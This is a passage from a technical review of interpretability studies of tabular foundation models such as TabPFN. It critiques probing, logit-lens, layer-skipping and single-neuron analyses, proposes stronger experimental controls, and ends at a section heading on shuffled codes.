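The probe learned a weight for each position in the sequence, averaged the hidden states with those weights, and made its prediction from the average. The moment vector became decodable around layer 7 and the coefficients around layer 12, the same order in which the formula uses them. The same probe could read the coefficients even though they changed from context to context, so these transformers had a code that was at least partly shared across contexts. Gupta and colleagues did not find such a code in TabPFN. The averaging may partly explain this difference, because it gave the probe hundreds of inputs, whereas a flattened table gives it tens of thousands.

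As a control, Akyürek and colleagues trained another transformer on problems whose coefficients were always 1, then probed it on data with random coefficients. The probes did much worse. This control is fairly easy to beat, since a network trained only on these problems can make correct predictions without using the labels. The probes also failed on the input layer, but their design made this likely. Inputs and labels occupied separate positions, and the probe averaged over positions before its nonlinear step, so it could not multiply each input by its own label. An untrained network with random weights would have been a stronger baseline, because it can form some of these products and might retain more information about the labels than the control network.

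A probe with a hidden layer outperformed the linear probe here, and Akyürek and colleagues concluded that the transformer encodes the coefficients nonlinearly. The better probe may instead have calculated them from other quantities in the hidden states. Comparing probes of different depths led to opposite conclusions in the two studies, and neither comparison establishes how the network encodes the coefficients.

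There is also some evidence that small transformers use this kind of information. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) used the hidden state at a label's position as a summary of the task in transformers trained on linear regression. The mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for random predictions. But *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that existing methods of extracting such summaries often fail on regression functions.

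Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, compared ordinary transformers with versions that had to compress the whole context into a small vector before the query could use it. In linear regression, a linear probe recovered the true coefficients from this bottleneck much better than from the raw examples. When the researchers edited the bottleneck to represent different coefficients, the predictions changed to match. They searched the ordinary transformers for parts they could edit in the same way but found none. TabPFN is like the ordinary transformers in that its query rows can attend directly to the context rows, so it does not have to summarise them as coefficients.

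The bottleneck models also predicted poorly when queries came from a distribution three times as wide as the one used in training. Replacing the learned prediction step with an exact dot product of coefficients and inputs largely fixed this. The models had extracted suitable coefficients but had not learned to multiply them correctly by unfamiliar inputs. Similarly, finding α and β in TabPFN would not show that it predicts by calculating αx + βy.

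These models were trained on only a narrow family of tasks, whereas TabPFN's training tables contain many kinds of function. Training entirely on linear regression therefore favors an internal code for coefficients more strongly than TabPFN's training does. The older results show that such a code is possible and suggest a better way to look for it.

### A more decisive experiment

An improved separate-tables design would use several thousand tables, each with its own coefficient pair drawn from a continuous range. The researcher would train the probe on some tables and test it on the rest, so that no test pair appears in training. Column grouping, shuffling and averaging over several passes would be turned off. The probe would receive the hidden state averaged over the context rows, separately for x, y and the label, which gives 576 inputs regardless of the number or order of the rows. For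 lower baselines, the researcher would apply the same probe to the raw table and to an untrained network.

Least squares would provide the upper baseline. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) uses it as the optimal method for noiseless linear functions, and here two rows are normally enough to recover α and β exactly. With noisy labels, least squares indicates how well the true coefficients can be recovered from the context. The researcher can also regress TabPFN's predictions on x and y, a method Akyürek and colleagues used to find the coefficients implied by a model's behaviour. A probe that matches these implied coefficients more closely than the least-squares ones would be reading something related to how TabPFN predicts. All the coefficients should be on the scale of the network's inputs after pre-processing.

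An extra query row can help test whether the coefficients can be read separately from the prediction. Every table would include the query x = 1, y = 1, in the network's units, for which the correct prediction is α + β. When α and β are independent and have equal variance, α − β is uncorrelated with that sum, so a probe that reads α − β from the query row must be using more than the prediction. A failure would be less informative, because TabPFN doesn't need α − β to answer this query.

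The switch design can also become a useful test if the researcher changes which coefficients each switch value stands for. Suppose switch value 7 stands for (2, −1) in the table used to train the probe. The researcher shuffles the same pairs among the switch values, so that 7 now stands for (−3, 4), generates new labels, and refits TabPFN with the same column order and random seed. The researcher then applies the old probe without retraining it. For rows with switch value 7, a probe that only looks up coefficients by switch value would still return (2, −1), while one that reads a shared code for coefficients would return (−3, 4). If the probe returned neither, that would be much stronger evidence than the original experiment provides that different fits use different codes, because the label scaling and the layout of the probe's input would have barely changed.

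## Does TabPFN compute a product before it adds?

Unlike a coefficient, the product of two columns changes from row to row, so a probe can look for it within one ordinary fit. Gupta and colleagues fitted TabPFN v2 to a table generated by

z = ab + c

and trained a linear probe to predict ab from the hidden states of test rows. In the flats example, a could be the area, b the local price per square metre and c a parking charge. The probe's R² rose sharply at layer 6 and fell at the last layer. Gupta and colleagues describe ab as a quantity that the model must compute before it can add c, and they took the result as evidence that TabPFN follows the mathematical order of operations.

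In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues probed only the answer token for a, b, c and ab. R² was very high from layer 5 until it dropped at the last layer. They concluded that the model copies the inputs into the answer token and encodes them there in different directions.

As with the coefficients, the paper gives no exact scores, input distribution or untrained baseline. Even complete scores would not show whether TabPFN computes the product before it adds, because ab equals z − c, so a linear probe can get ab by subtracting c from z.

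### Recovering the product by subtraction

The size of this effect depends on the inputs. The calculation below is not a published result. It assumes that a, b and c are independent standard normal variables, as they are in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, a later study of the same function in TabPFN-2.5.

Under this assumption, ab and c each have a variance of 1, and z has a variance of 2. The covariance of ab with z is 1, so a linear probe that can read only z already reaches an R² of 1²/(1 × 2) = 0.5 for the product. If it can also read c, it can subtract. Suppose that one probe reads z with an R² of 0.98 and another reads c with an R² of 0.99. Their error variances are 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 and 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The error in the difference is largest when the two errors reinforce each other completely, which gives a variance of

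(√0.04 + √0.01)² = 0.09

The R² for ab is therefore at least 0.91, even if the network never multiplies a by b. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the R² is 0.95. The lower bound falls quickly as the two probes get worse.

| R² for z | R² for c | Lowest R² for ab | R² for ab if errors are uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

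If a researcher fits the probes for ab, c and z to the same rows by least squares, the ab weights are exactly the z weights minus the c weights, so the ab probe adds no information to the other two. The answer token also contains c and, from layer 5, a readable z, so finding ab there is weak evidence that ab has its own direction.

A raw-table baseline would not expose this problem, because it scores 0 when the inputs are centred, which would make a probe score of 0.95 look impressive. A better baseline adds the model's prediction to the three columns. If that prediction has an R² of 0.98, subtracting the exact value of c gives ab with an R² of 0.96, so a probe could score only slightly higher.

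### Why the order of the layers doesn't settle it

In the published curves, ab and z become readable in the answer token at the same layer, although one might expect ab to become readable first if TabPFN multiplied before adding. But if a network has computed ab and still holds c separately, a linear probe can also add them and read z before the network has done the addition. With R² values of 0.95 for ab and 0.99 for c, z is readable with an R² of about 0.95 or more. The early appearance of z therefore doesn't count against Gupta and colleagues either.

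The product can show up before the answer only in a part of the network where c is not readable. One place to look is the vectors for a and b in the first layers, before feature attention has brought c into them. Finding ab but not z there would favour the order-of-operations reading. Erasing z and c from the hidden states before probing would also erase ab, because ab is an exact linear combination of the two.

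The two experiments also differ on when the product becomes readable. The first probe used the hidden states of the whole row, and its score rose at layer 6, one layer after the product became readable in the answer token alone. If the first probe's input included the answer token, it contained everything the second probe used, so the delay probably comes from overfitting to a much longer input. The paper's formula for the input size could also mean that Gupta and colleagues left the answer token out. In that case, the column vectors may have received the information from the answer token through feature attention, whereas an intermediate step would pass it from the columns to the answer token.

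Gupta and colleagues attribute the later fall in the product's score to the network constructing its final output. But the probe scores for the coefficients, the inputs and the sum z all fall at the last layer too. If the product's score fell because the network had absorbed the product into the sum, the score for the sum should have held up. A simpler explanation is that the last layer encodes everything differently.

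### Predicting z without multiplying

TabPFN receives rows and labels but not the formula, so there may be no order of operations for it to follow. The same function has other forms, such as

z = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4 + c

and a network that used this one would square two sums instead of multiplying a by b.

A network could also average the labels of similar rows. Take a query row with a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0.5, for which the correct answer is 1.5. Suppose the context contains these three rows nearby:

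| a | b | c | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.49 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.39 |
| 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.70 |

Their labels average 1.53, which is close to the right answer, even though no step multiplies a by b. Once the average reaches the answer token, a probe can subtract c from it, which makes it look as if the network contains the product. This could realistically happen in TabPFN v2, because Biloš and colleagues found that an attention-weighted average of context labels correlates strongly with its regression predictions, although it does not fully account for them.

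Queries outside the range of the context can help distinguish these methods. If a, b and c all lie between −1 and 1 in the context, no label exceeds 2, so no average of the labels can either. For a query with a = 2, b = 2 and c = 0, multiplication gives 4, so a prediction near 4 would rule out pure averaging. A low prediction would be less informative, because a network might multiply correctly only for familiar values.

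Order of operations makes more sense for a language model, whose input contains the operators. Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, gave LLaMA 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, expressions with three numbers and two operators, such as 2 + 3 × 3. The model answered 4,401 of 8,547 correctly. They then applied the model's final output step to earlier layers. In 63.6% of the correctly answered prompts, the intermediate result was the top-ranked output at some layer between 16 and 27. This method doesn't use a trained probe, which could itself learn to subtract. Some of these results could still be copied from the input. In 3 × 1 + 4, for example, the product is 3, which is already in the prompt.

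A researcher could run the same check in TabPFN by applying the decoder to the answer token after each layer and seeing whether the decoder's output tracks ab before it tracks ab + c. A negative result would be only weak evidence that TabPFN doesn't compute the product first, because the network could represent the product in a form that the decoder cannot read.

### Targets that rule out subtraction

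A better experiment would use labels from which a linear probe cannot recover the product. For independent standard normal inputs, it is easy to calculate the highest R² that a linear formula in a, b, c and the label can reach when predicting the product.

| Label given to TabPFN | Probe target | Best R² from the columns and label |
|---|---|---|
| ab + c | ab | 1.00 |
| ab + c | ac | 0 |
| abc | ab | 0 |
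| ab + (c² − 1)/√2 | ab | 0.50 |
| c | ab | 0 |

The product ac is a control for the original experiment, because predicting ab + c does not require it. If a probe can recover both ab and ac, the network probably mixes its inputs in ways that make many products recoverable. If the probe can recover only ab, that explanation becomes less likely, but subtracting c from ab + c could still explain the result.

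If the label is abc, a probe can't recover ab by subtracting c from the answer. But the network could compute ab, ac or bc first, so the researcher should probe for all three. The label with c² stays closer to the original question. Its second term has the same variance as c had, but a probe can no longer remove it by reading the column c. An R² for ab well above 0.5 would mean that the hidden states contain more than the inputs and the answer.

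The last row of the table is a control that requires no retraining, because TabPFN learns in context. The researcher keeps every value of a, b and c but replaces the labels with c, so the task no longer involves a product. If ab remains just as readable, the task contributed little to the score in the original experiment.

An untrained baseline is still necessary, especially as column grouping may put a and b in the same vector from the start, where even a random feed-forward network can mix them. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, show how strong such a baseline can be on a similar problem. They trained small transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. For the digit in position D, the formula is

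⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where the brackets mean rounding down. For N = 500, B = 12 and D = 1, the quotient is 41.67, which rounds down to 41 and leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 12. The models were right 99.83% of the time on combinations of N and B that they had not met in training. Linear probes read the quotient N/Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.50 from the raw inputs. But some of the intermediate quantities were almost as readable before training. For the quotient, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one.

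### Intervening on the product

Darade and Thorat also tested whether their models used the quotient. It was most readable at the position of the input D, so they replaced what the output positions read from there with what they read from the same position in another prompt. When the other prompt differed only in N or only in B, the answer never changed, although the quotient was different. When it differed only in D, the model gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions were therefore reading D, and the quotient stored with it did not affect the answer through this route. Darade and Thorat do not rule out that the model computes something similar later, at the output positions.

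To test whether TabPFN computes ab before adding c, the intervention has to come earlier than the answer token, on the vectors for the columns. Pushing the answer token along the probe's direction for ab would be a poor test. Raising ab while leaving c unchanged also raises z, so the prediction could move by the expected amount even if the network stores only the answer.

A version of Darade and Thorat's test could do this. In the same query row, with a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0.5, the researcher would replace only what the answer token reads from b's vector, using a donor row with the same c. The predictions depend on what b's vector carries.

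| Donor row | If b's vector carries only b | If b's vector carries ab |
|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| a = 2, b = 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

These numbers apply when the answer token has no other source for the same quantity. The test also requires a and b to have separate vectors, because a vector with copies of both would give the same results as one with their product. The researcher would then need to edit the direction for ab within b's vector, at a layer where neither c nor z is readable from it.

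*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* reports the closest published intervention. The study ran TabPFN-2.5 on rows with a corrupted b and copied in the output of feature attention from clean runs, one vector position at a time. In the first five layers, copying at the position labelled b restored the whole prediction, copying at the one labelled a restored about 55% of it, and copying at the one labelled c did almost nothing. By the last layer, copying at the answer token's position restored nearly all of the prediction. Information about b therefore moves into the answer token, but it could arrive as b or as the product ab.

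The labels on these positions are also doubtful. According to the same study, pre-processing expands the three columns to seven, and the model then groups these in threes. If the columns keep their order, the first position holds a, b and c, the second holds transformed copies of all three, and the third holds only an added fingerprint column. That would explain why the position labelled c seemed not to matter even though the function depends on c.

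The study's steering experiment does not test whether TabPFN encodes the product either. The steering direction was the average hidden state of ordinary rows minus that of the same rows with b set to zero. With centred inputs, ab averages about zero in both groups, so a linear code for ab would largely cancel out in the subtraction. Steering along this direction had almost no effect on predictions, which is expected whether or not TabPFN encodes the product.

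Evidence for staged computation can be much stronger than a probe score. In *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on labels produced in two steps: a fixed nonlinear function transformed the inputs, then a linear function that changed with each context turned the result into a label. Probes suggested that the lower layers computed the first step and the upper layers learned the second from the context. To check this, Guo and colleagues detached the upper layers, gave them a newly trained input layer, and tested them on ordinary linear regression problems. The detached layers performed almost optimally.

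A similar test could cut TabPFN at layer 6 and feed the later layers tables in which ab is already a column. Success would show that those layers can add a product to c, but not that the earlier layers compute one. TabPFN is also less likely to have such a fixed division of labour. Guo and colleagues used the same nonlinear function throughout training, so their model's weights could specialise in it, whereas TabPFN has to infer from each new context whether a product matters.

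## At which layer does the prediction appear?

The probes for coefficients and products began to succeed around layers 5 and 6 of TabPFN v2. To judge whether those quantities are steps towards the prediction, we also need to know where the prediction forms. Published results place this anywhere from layer 5 to layer 9 of twelve, and much of the disagreement comes from how each group reads the hidden states.

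### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A network's decoder normally receives only the output of the last layer. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020, applies the same decoder to an earlier layer. If h_L is the answer token's hidden state after layer L and g is the decoder, then

prediction at layer L = g(h_L)

The method needs no training, so a good prediction means that layer L already holds the answer in a form the decoder can read. A bad prediction could mean either that the answer is absent or that the layer represents it differently. For example, layer 5 might represent a flat's rent along a different direction from the last layer, and the decoder would then miss it.

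Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens in 2023 to deal with this problem. It adds a learned linear map for each layer:

prediction at layer L = g(A_L h_L + b_L)

Balef and colleagues adapted the idea to tabular models. They froze the network and continued training a separate copy of the decoder for each layer, using synthetic tables. TabPFN v2's decoder has a hidden layer of 768 units, so each copy can do some calculation itself.

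The per-layer decoders are trained only on other tables, so they can predict well on a new table only if the answer token already reflects the new context. An ordinary probe is trained on labelled rows from the same table it is tested on, so the probe itself can learn how the columns relate to the label.

### Layer 5, layer 8 or layer 9

Gupta and colleagues tested TabPFN v2 on linear functions and on the product of two columns plus a third. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe could read the answer z from the answer token with a very high R². The logit lens came close to the true answer only around layer 8, and layer 7 was important for this change. They concluded that the network computes the answer early and then uses several layers to convert it into the decoder's format.

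The probe is weaker evidence for an early answer than it seems, because the input columns also become readable in the answer token at layer 5. If the table follows one fixed linear function, a linear probe can learn the coefficients from its training rows and calculate z from x and y, even if the model has not. A linear probe cannot multiply two columns, but a linear approximation may still predict the answer well. If a, b and c are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best linear formula in the three columns predicts ab + c with an R² of 0.95. If they are independent standard normal variables, the best linear formula has an R² of only 0.5.

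Per-layer decoders avoid this problem. Balef and colleagues tested them on TabPFN versions 1, 2 and 2.5, TabICL, and two sizes of LimiX, another tabular foundation model. The data were 15 binary classification tasks from TabArena and 34 from PMLBmini, a collection of tables with at most 500 rows. In all six models, the per-layer decoders improved abruptly and did well in early layers, while the original decoder needed more depth. The paper shows these results as curves, without exact scores. The results are good evidence that label information from the context reaches the query rows early, although the decoders' hidden units could still be finishing the calculation.

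Biloš and colleagues instead found that the prediction appears abruptly, late in the network. They trained a logistic-regression probe, a linear classifier, at each layer of TabPFN v2 on 49 classification datasets. Layers are numbered from zero.

| Layer | Mean probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Input | 0.394 |
| 0 | 0.307 |
| 2 | 0.287 |
| 5 | 0.445 |
| 8 | 0.467 |
| 9 | 0.780 |
| 10 | 0.798 |
| 11 | 0.602 |

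TabPFN v2 itself scored 0.854, and Biloš and colleagues concluded that it builds class-readable hidden states late, essentially at a single layer.

### Training on context rows or query rows

The scores before layer 9 are suspiciously low. They are worse than always guessing a dataset's most common class, which scores about 0.50 on this benchmark, and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the raw columns scores 0.77. A probe that does worse than guessing has probably learned something misleading.

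The paper's main text describes training the probe on context rows and testing it on query rows. In TabPFN v2, the label vector of a context row contains the known label from the start, whereas that of a query row contains only a dummy value. A probe trained on context rows can therefore succeed on them by reading off the known label, which does not help on query rows. Balef and colleagues avoided this problem by training their probes on additional query rows, whose labels they withheld from the model.

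This explanation is an inference, and the paper's appendix describes a different procedure, with training and test rows both taken from the context. Under that procedure, however, a probe on context label vectors should have been nearly perfect from the beginning. Results at the last layer also suggest a mismatch between context and query rows. TabPFN's decoder predicts well from the query rows' answer tokens there, so the information is present. Yet when Biloš and colleagues trained a new network with one hidden layer on the context rows' final hidden states, its accuracy on query rows was about 25 points below TabPFN's.

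Mitra is a useful comparison because Biloš and colleagues left its label vector out of the probe. Accuracy rose from 0.576 after the first layer to 0.713 after the fourth and 0.777 after the ninth. This rise is much smoother than TabPFN's, although they describe both as late jumps.

If the explanation is right, TabPFN's jump at layer 9 marks where query rows begin to encode their predicted class the same way context rows encode their known class. The prediction could already have been decodable in another form several layers earlier. Layer 9 still matters, since its attention weights closely track the final prediction. The regression version of TabPFN v2 shows the same pattern one layer earlier, roughly where the logit lens started to work for Gupta and colleagues.

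The layer at which the prediction seems to appear can also depend on the score used. Balef and colleagues mainly report ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive row gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If a decoder gives every positive row a probability of 0.4 and every negative row 0.1, its ROC-AUC is 1. But with a cut-off of 0.5 it labels every row negative, so its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, is 0.5. In their curves, the original decoder reached a good ROC-AUC several layers before it reached a good balanced accuracy. A study that measured only accuracy would therefore place the prediction at a later layer, even with the same hidden states.

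### Why TabICLv2 seems to know the answer from the start

Biloš and colleagues found class information in TabICLv2 almost immediately, but their layer 0 is the first of the network's final 12 layers and follows six others that process columns and compress rows. A classifier can also reach part of the early score without a neural network. The table compares two simple classifiers on the same 49 datasets, on which TabICLv2 scores 0.864.

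| Classifier | Raw columns | After layer 0 | After layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five nearest context rows | 0.772 | 0.824 | 0.856 |
| Nearest class average | not reported | 0.761 | 0.854 |

How early the prediction seems to appear depends on the classifier applied to the hidden states. A nearest-neighbour classifier achieves a little over half of the model's advantage over the raw columns after layer 0. A classifier based on class averages is more than 10 percentage points less accurate than the model at layer 0, and its accuracy rises fairly steadily through to the last layer. The nearest-neighbour classifier can draw more complicated boundaries between classes, so it is more accurate on hidden states that are only partly organised.

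### Frozen and retrained probes

Biloš and colleagues also ran their TabICLv2 test, described earlier, on TabPFN v2. They set one component's output to zero, then compared a frozen probe trained on the intact network with a probe retrained on the altered network.

In TabPFN v2, removing the feed-forward network in layer 0 lowered the frozen probe's accuracy at layer 9 by 37.6 points, from 0.780 to 0.404. Biloš and colleagues reported that a retrained probe still recovered some class information, and they concluded that layer 0 sets up a coordinate system that the later layers rely on. Removing the feed-forward network in layer 9 lowered the frozen probe's accuracy by 32.9 points.

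The detailed scores support this reading better for layer 9 than for layer 0. On a subset of 11 datasets, retrained probes lost only 6.3 points without layer 9's feed-forward network, but lost 48.1 points without layer 0's, which reduced their score to about 0.43. Class information may still be present after layer 0's network is removed, but a linear probe recovers little of it.

The contrast was clearer in TabICLv2 with its last column-processing block removed. But the retrained probe's accuracy there, 0.752, is below the 0.772 that nearest neighbours reach on the raw columns, so the probe may only be using column values that passed through the damaged network. After the last layer, the retrained probe scored 0.602 and the frozen one 0.704. A new probe trained on suitable data should at least match an old one, since it could use the same weights, so training on context rows may have distorted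 this comparison too.

### Skipping layers and reusing one

Balef and colleagues skipped whole layers and measured the effect on the prediction. Skipping an early layer usually harmed the prediction most, while skipping a middle or late one often made little difference. Skipping early layers did less harm in TabICL and the smaller LimiX model than in the other models, probably because both process the columns more heavily beforehand.

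Applying the per-layer decoders to every layer after a skipped one showed that performance often dropped immediately and then recovered, especially in TabPFN v2. Later layers had therefore compensated for the missing one, an effect called self-repair. Most models could not recover from losing the first layer. Swapping two neighbouring layers also hurt performance, more than it does in language models, which suggests that the layers are not interchangeable even when the model can do without one of them.

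The next experiment tested whether a network needs different weights at each layer by training three versions of nanoTabPFN, a small reimplementation of TabPFN, on the same kind of synthetic tables.

| Version | Parameters | Training time (GPU hours) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six different layers | 3,717,514 | 62.3 | baseline |
| One layer, used six times | 750,154 | 68.8 | about the same |
| One layer, used once | 750,154 | 11.9 | clearly worse |

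The looped model matched the six-layer one with 20% of its parameters and the same number of computation steps. It needed the repeated processing but not six separate sets of weights. Both models were well behind TabPFN-2.5, so it is uncertain whether this holds at full scale. The result also doesn't show that the layers of an ordinary six-layer model all do the same thing, because training can reach similar accuracy in different ways.

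### Replacing most of the layers with a linear map

Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, went further and replaced long runs of layers with a single linear map. They ran the full model on a table and recorded the hidden states before and after the run of layers. If these are H_s and H_e, they used a form of linear regression to find W and b such that

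H_e ≈ H_s W + b

The fit uses at most 500 rows and needs no labels. For models like TabPFN v2, which keep separate vectors for different columns, each column position gets its own map. The remaining layers and the decoder do not change.

Across eight models and 171 classification datasets, replacing half of the layers with a map lowered the median ROC-AUC by at most 0.002. The most extreme test replaced 23 of 24 layers, or 96%. (An earlier abstract by Cannistraci and Vogt gave the maximum as about 94%.) With a single layer left, TabPFN-3 lost only 0.009 on a large hospital dataset. TabPFN v2 lost the most, an average of 0.101 across the benchmark datasets. When Cannistraci and Vogt removed the same layers without adding a map, most models fell to chance level, so the layers had contributed to the predictions.

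Because the linear map is fitted to the table it will be used on, its success does not show that most layers perform a simple linear operation. Suppose some layers estimate from the context that each square metre adds 15 to the rent, then multiply a flat's area by 15. Estimating the slope is not a linear operation on the table, but for new flats in this table the result is just multiplication by 15, which a linear map can copy. If the next table has a slope of 20, the original layers can estimate the new slope, but the map will still multiply by 15.

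When Cannistraci and Vogt fitted the map for nanoTabPFN on 20 other synthetic tables instead of the target table, ROC-AUC fell to between 0.43 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. Maps transferred better between datasets in larger models that compress rows first. When a map replaced half of TabICL's layers, ROC-AUC on a hospital dataset fell by 0.004 if the map was fitted on another hospital dataset with the same number of columns, and by 0.003 if it was fitted on the target dataset itself. For TabICL and TabPFN-3, maps kept most of their benefit even on unrelated datasets. Some of the later processing in these models may therefore be similar across tables.

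Even when single layers can be replaced successfully, errors can build up when many are replaced one after another. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that replacing the last layer of Mistral 7B, a language model, with a linear map raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 1.71. Replacing five layers one after another raised it by 151, because each replacement changed the inputs to the next. Cannistraci and Vogt avoided this build-up by fitting one map across the whole run of layers.

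Regression depends more on depth than classification does. Replacing half of the layers lowered median R² by between 0.001 and 0.026, but leaving only one layer lowered it by 0.132 in TabPFN-3. Most of the single-layer regressors made predictions that were shrunk towards the mean, and some models also ranked the rows less accurately. The experiments on slopes and products all use regression, so the near-perfect classification results are weak evidence of how many layers those calculations need.

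### Are there stages of computation?

Balef and colleagues divide the process into four stages. The network first maps its inputs into a form that later layers can use, then builds features that separate the classes. It then converts the result into the decoder's format and finally calibrates the prediction. The conversion stage was clear only in TabPFN v2 and 2.5.

For TabPFN v2, the evidence is strongest for the first stage. Skipping layer 0, removing its feed-forward network and replacing the whole layer with a linear map all do unusual damage. In the linear-map experiment on eight clinical datasets, replacing any other single layer lowered ROC-AUC by at most 0.043. The gap between per-layer decoders and the original decoder is also good evidence that late layers change the form of an answer that is already largely present.

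The middle of the network is harder to interpret. Balef and colleagues found that a probe trained on one layer works better on later layers than on earlier ones. This fits their view that each layer adds information and preserves what came before, but it doesn't show what that information is. A network that estimates slopes and one that averages the labels of similar rows could both produce this pattern. The looped model also improved from one pass to the next with the same weights, so a network can compute in stages without having layers that specialise in each stage.

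If label information is already available around layer 5, finding a coefficient or product at layer 6, as the earlier probes did, does not show that it is an intermediate step in computing the prediction. A fair comparison would use the same kind of readout for the label and for the coefficient or product, train it on query rows from other tables, and include the raw columns as a baseline.

Some tables may also need depth more than benchmark averages suggest. With one layer left, the models that use one vector per row had their largest average loss, 0.128, on monks-2, whose label follows a logical rule. Losses also tended to be larger on larger datasets. A direct test would generate tables whose rules need one, two or three successive operations, with the same number of rows and amount of noise. If per-layer decoders first recovered the answer at later layers for the longer rules, that would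 be evidence that the extra layers carry out successive steps.

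## Do single neurons in TabPFN stand for medical concepts?

Linear probes combine hundreds of numbers from the hidden states. It would be simpler if just one of those numbers, which this research calls a neuron, stood for something recognisable. Neuroscientists call a neuron that responds to only one concept a "grandmother cell". *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looks for such neurons in TabPFN v2, using medical diagnoses as the concepts.

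Their data cover visits to one hospital's emergency department between 2011 and 2019. Each visit is a row with 64 columns, such as vital signs, chief complaints and earlier illnesses. Knauer and Rodner fitted TabPFN to four yes-or-no questions: whether the patient died in hospital, moved to intensive care within 12 hours, had either of these outcomes, or was admitted. The concepts were codes from the International Classification of Diseases, which TabPFN did not have to predict. These codes form a hierarchy in which R570 is cardiogenic shock, R57 is shock of any kind, and R covers all signs and symptoms. The main results all concern one-letter codes, of which the data contain 24.

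### Scoring a neuron

TabPFN v2's 12 layers have 192 neurons each, or 2,304 in total. For each code, Knauer and Rodner rank all of them by the mutual information between the neuron's value and the presence of the code. A neuron with rank r has

surprisal = −ln(r / 2,304)

The top neuron scores ln(2,304) = 7.74, a middling one about 0.69, and the last one 0. Selectivity is the share of a neuron's total surprisal that comes from one code:

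selectivity = surprisal for this code / sum of its surprisals for all codes

For each task, they kept the neuron-code pairs that no other pair beat on both scores. From these they picked the pair with the highest sum of scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Neuron | Code | Rank | Surprisal | Selectivity | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 113, layer 12 | Q, congenital malformations | 5 | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.0000021 |
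| Admission | 49, layer 8 | V, transport accidents | 7 | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
| Death | 78, layer 9 | V, transport accidents | 7 | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | 62, layer 1 | V, transport accidents | 1 | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four results are statistically significant. Knauer and Rodner call these two the first evidence of moderately selective neurons for high-level concepts in a tabular foundation model. They also conclude that they found no grandmother cells, because no selectivity exceeded 0.73.

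### Recomputing a p-value

The significance test asks how often such scores would arise if no neuron favoured any code. If a neuron's surprisals for C codes are independent, its selectivity for a given code reaches s with probability (1 − s)^(C−1). With N neurons, the combined p-value is

p = 2NC × min(r/N, (1 − s)^(C−1))

with a ceiling of 1. The factor 2NC corrects for testing two scores on every pair.

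For the intensive-care neuron, r/N is 5/2,304, or 0.0022. With 24 codes, the selectivity term is smaller, at 0.27²³, or about 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Multiplying this term by 2 × 2,304 × 24 = 110,592 gives a p-value of about 9 × 10⁻⁹, far below the published 2.1 × 10⁻⁶. The same calculation gives 0.00002 for admission and 0.003 for death, so the result for death would also be significant.

The published values fit the formula if C was about 20 for intensive care, 18 for admission and 16 for death. The paper doesn't explain these differences. Some codes may have been absent from the smaller samples, but this doesn't fully account for the pattern, because the implied C is lower for admission than for intensive care, even though admission had the largest training sample (10,000 rows, against 2,712 for intensive care).

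Surprisal cannot make a result significant under this formula. Even a top-ranked neuron has r/N = 1/N, which the correction raises to 2C, or 48. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that significance therefore depends on selectivity alone.

### How a rare code could win by chance

A rank doesn't measure how strong an association is. Some neuron has to rank first for every code, so a surprisal of 7.74 would occur even in a network with random weights, or with codes assigned to patients at random.

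Selectivity also depends on ranks. A selectivity of 0.73 means that the intensive-care neuron's surprisals for the other 23 codes add up to only 2.27, or about 0.1 each, which places it in roughly the bottom tenth of neurons for a typical code. Hardly any neuron would rank so low so consistently if ranks were independent across codes. But a neuron that barely varies between patients would rank low for nearly all common diagnoses, because it carries little information about any of them.

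In an extreme case, the neurons could have the same order for 23 codes, while the order for the last code is pure noise because few patients have it. The chance that at least one of the last code's top five neurons comes from the bottom 9.4% on the other codes would then be 1 − 0.906⁵, or 39%. That neuron would have a selectivity of at least 0.73, which the published test would treat as almost impossible. Knauer and Rodner list the independence assumption among their limitations and note that it ignores the network's layers and the hierarchy of codes.

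We can't tell whether this explains the results without knowing how many patients had codes Q and V, and the paper doesn't give those counts. It does report that V appears in many of the other pairs with the best combinations of scores, across tasks as different as predicting death and predicting admission. A code with a noisy ranking would produce this pattern, but a real signal could too.

The proposed interpretation of neuron 49 is also weak. Knauer and Rodner suggest that it may respond to signs of chest injury after a traffic accident. Among patients with code V, the columns most closely associated with the neuron were recent hospital stays, oxygen saturation and the urgency assigned at triage. All three plausibly predict admission, which the model was fitted to predict, so the neuron could just track the risk of admission.

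The study compared its own search with two kinds of sparse probe, each used to choose one neuron per code, and the search scored better. This was inevitable, because the search evaluated every possible neuron-code pair on the same two scores used for the comparison. The study includes no comparison with shuffled codes or an untrained network, and no ablation.

### A second study with shuffled codes

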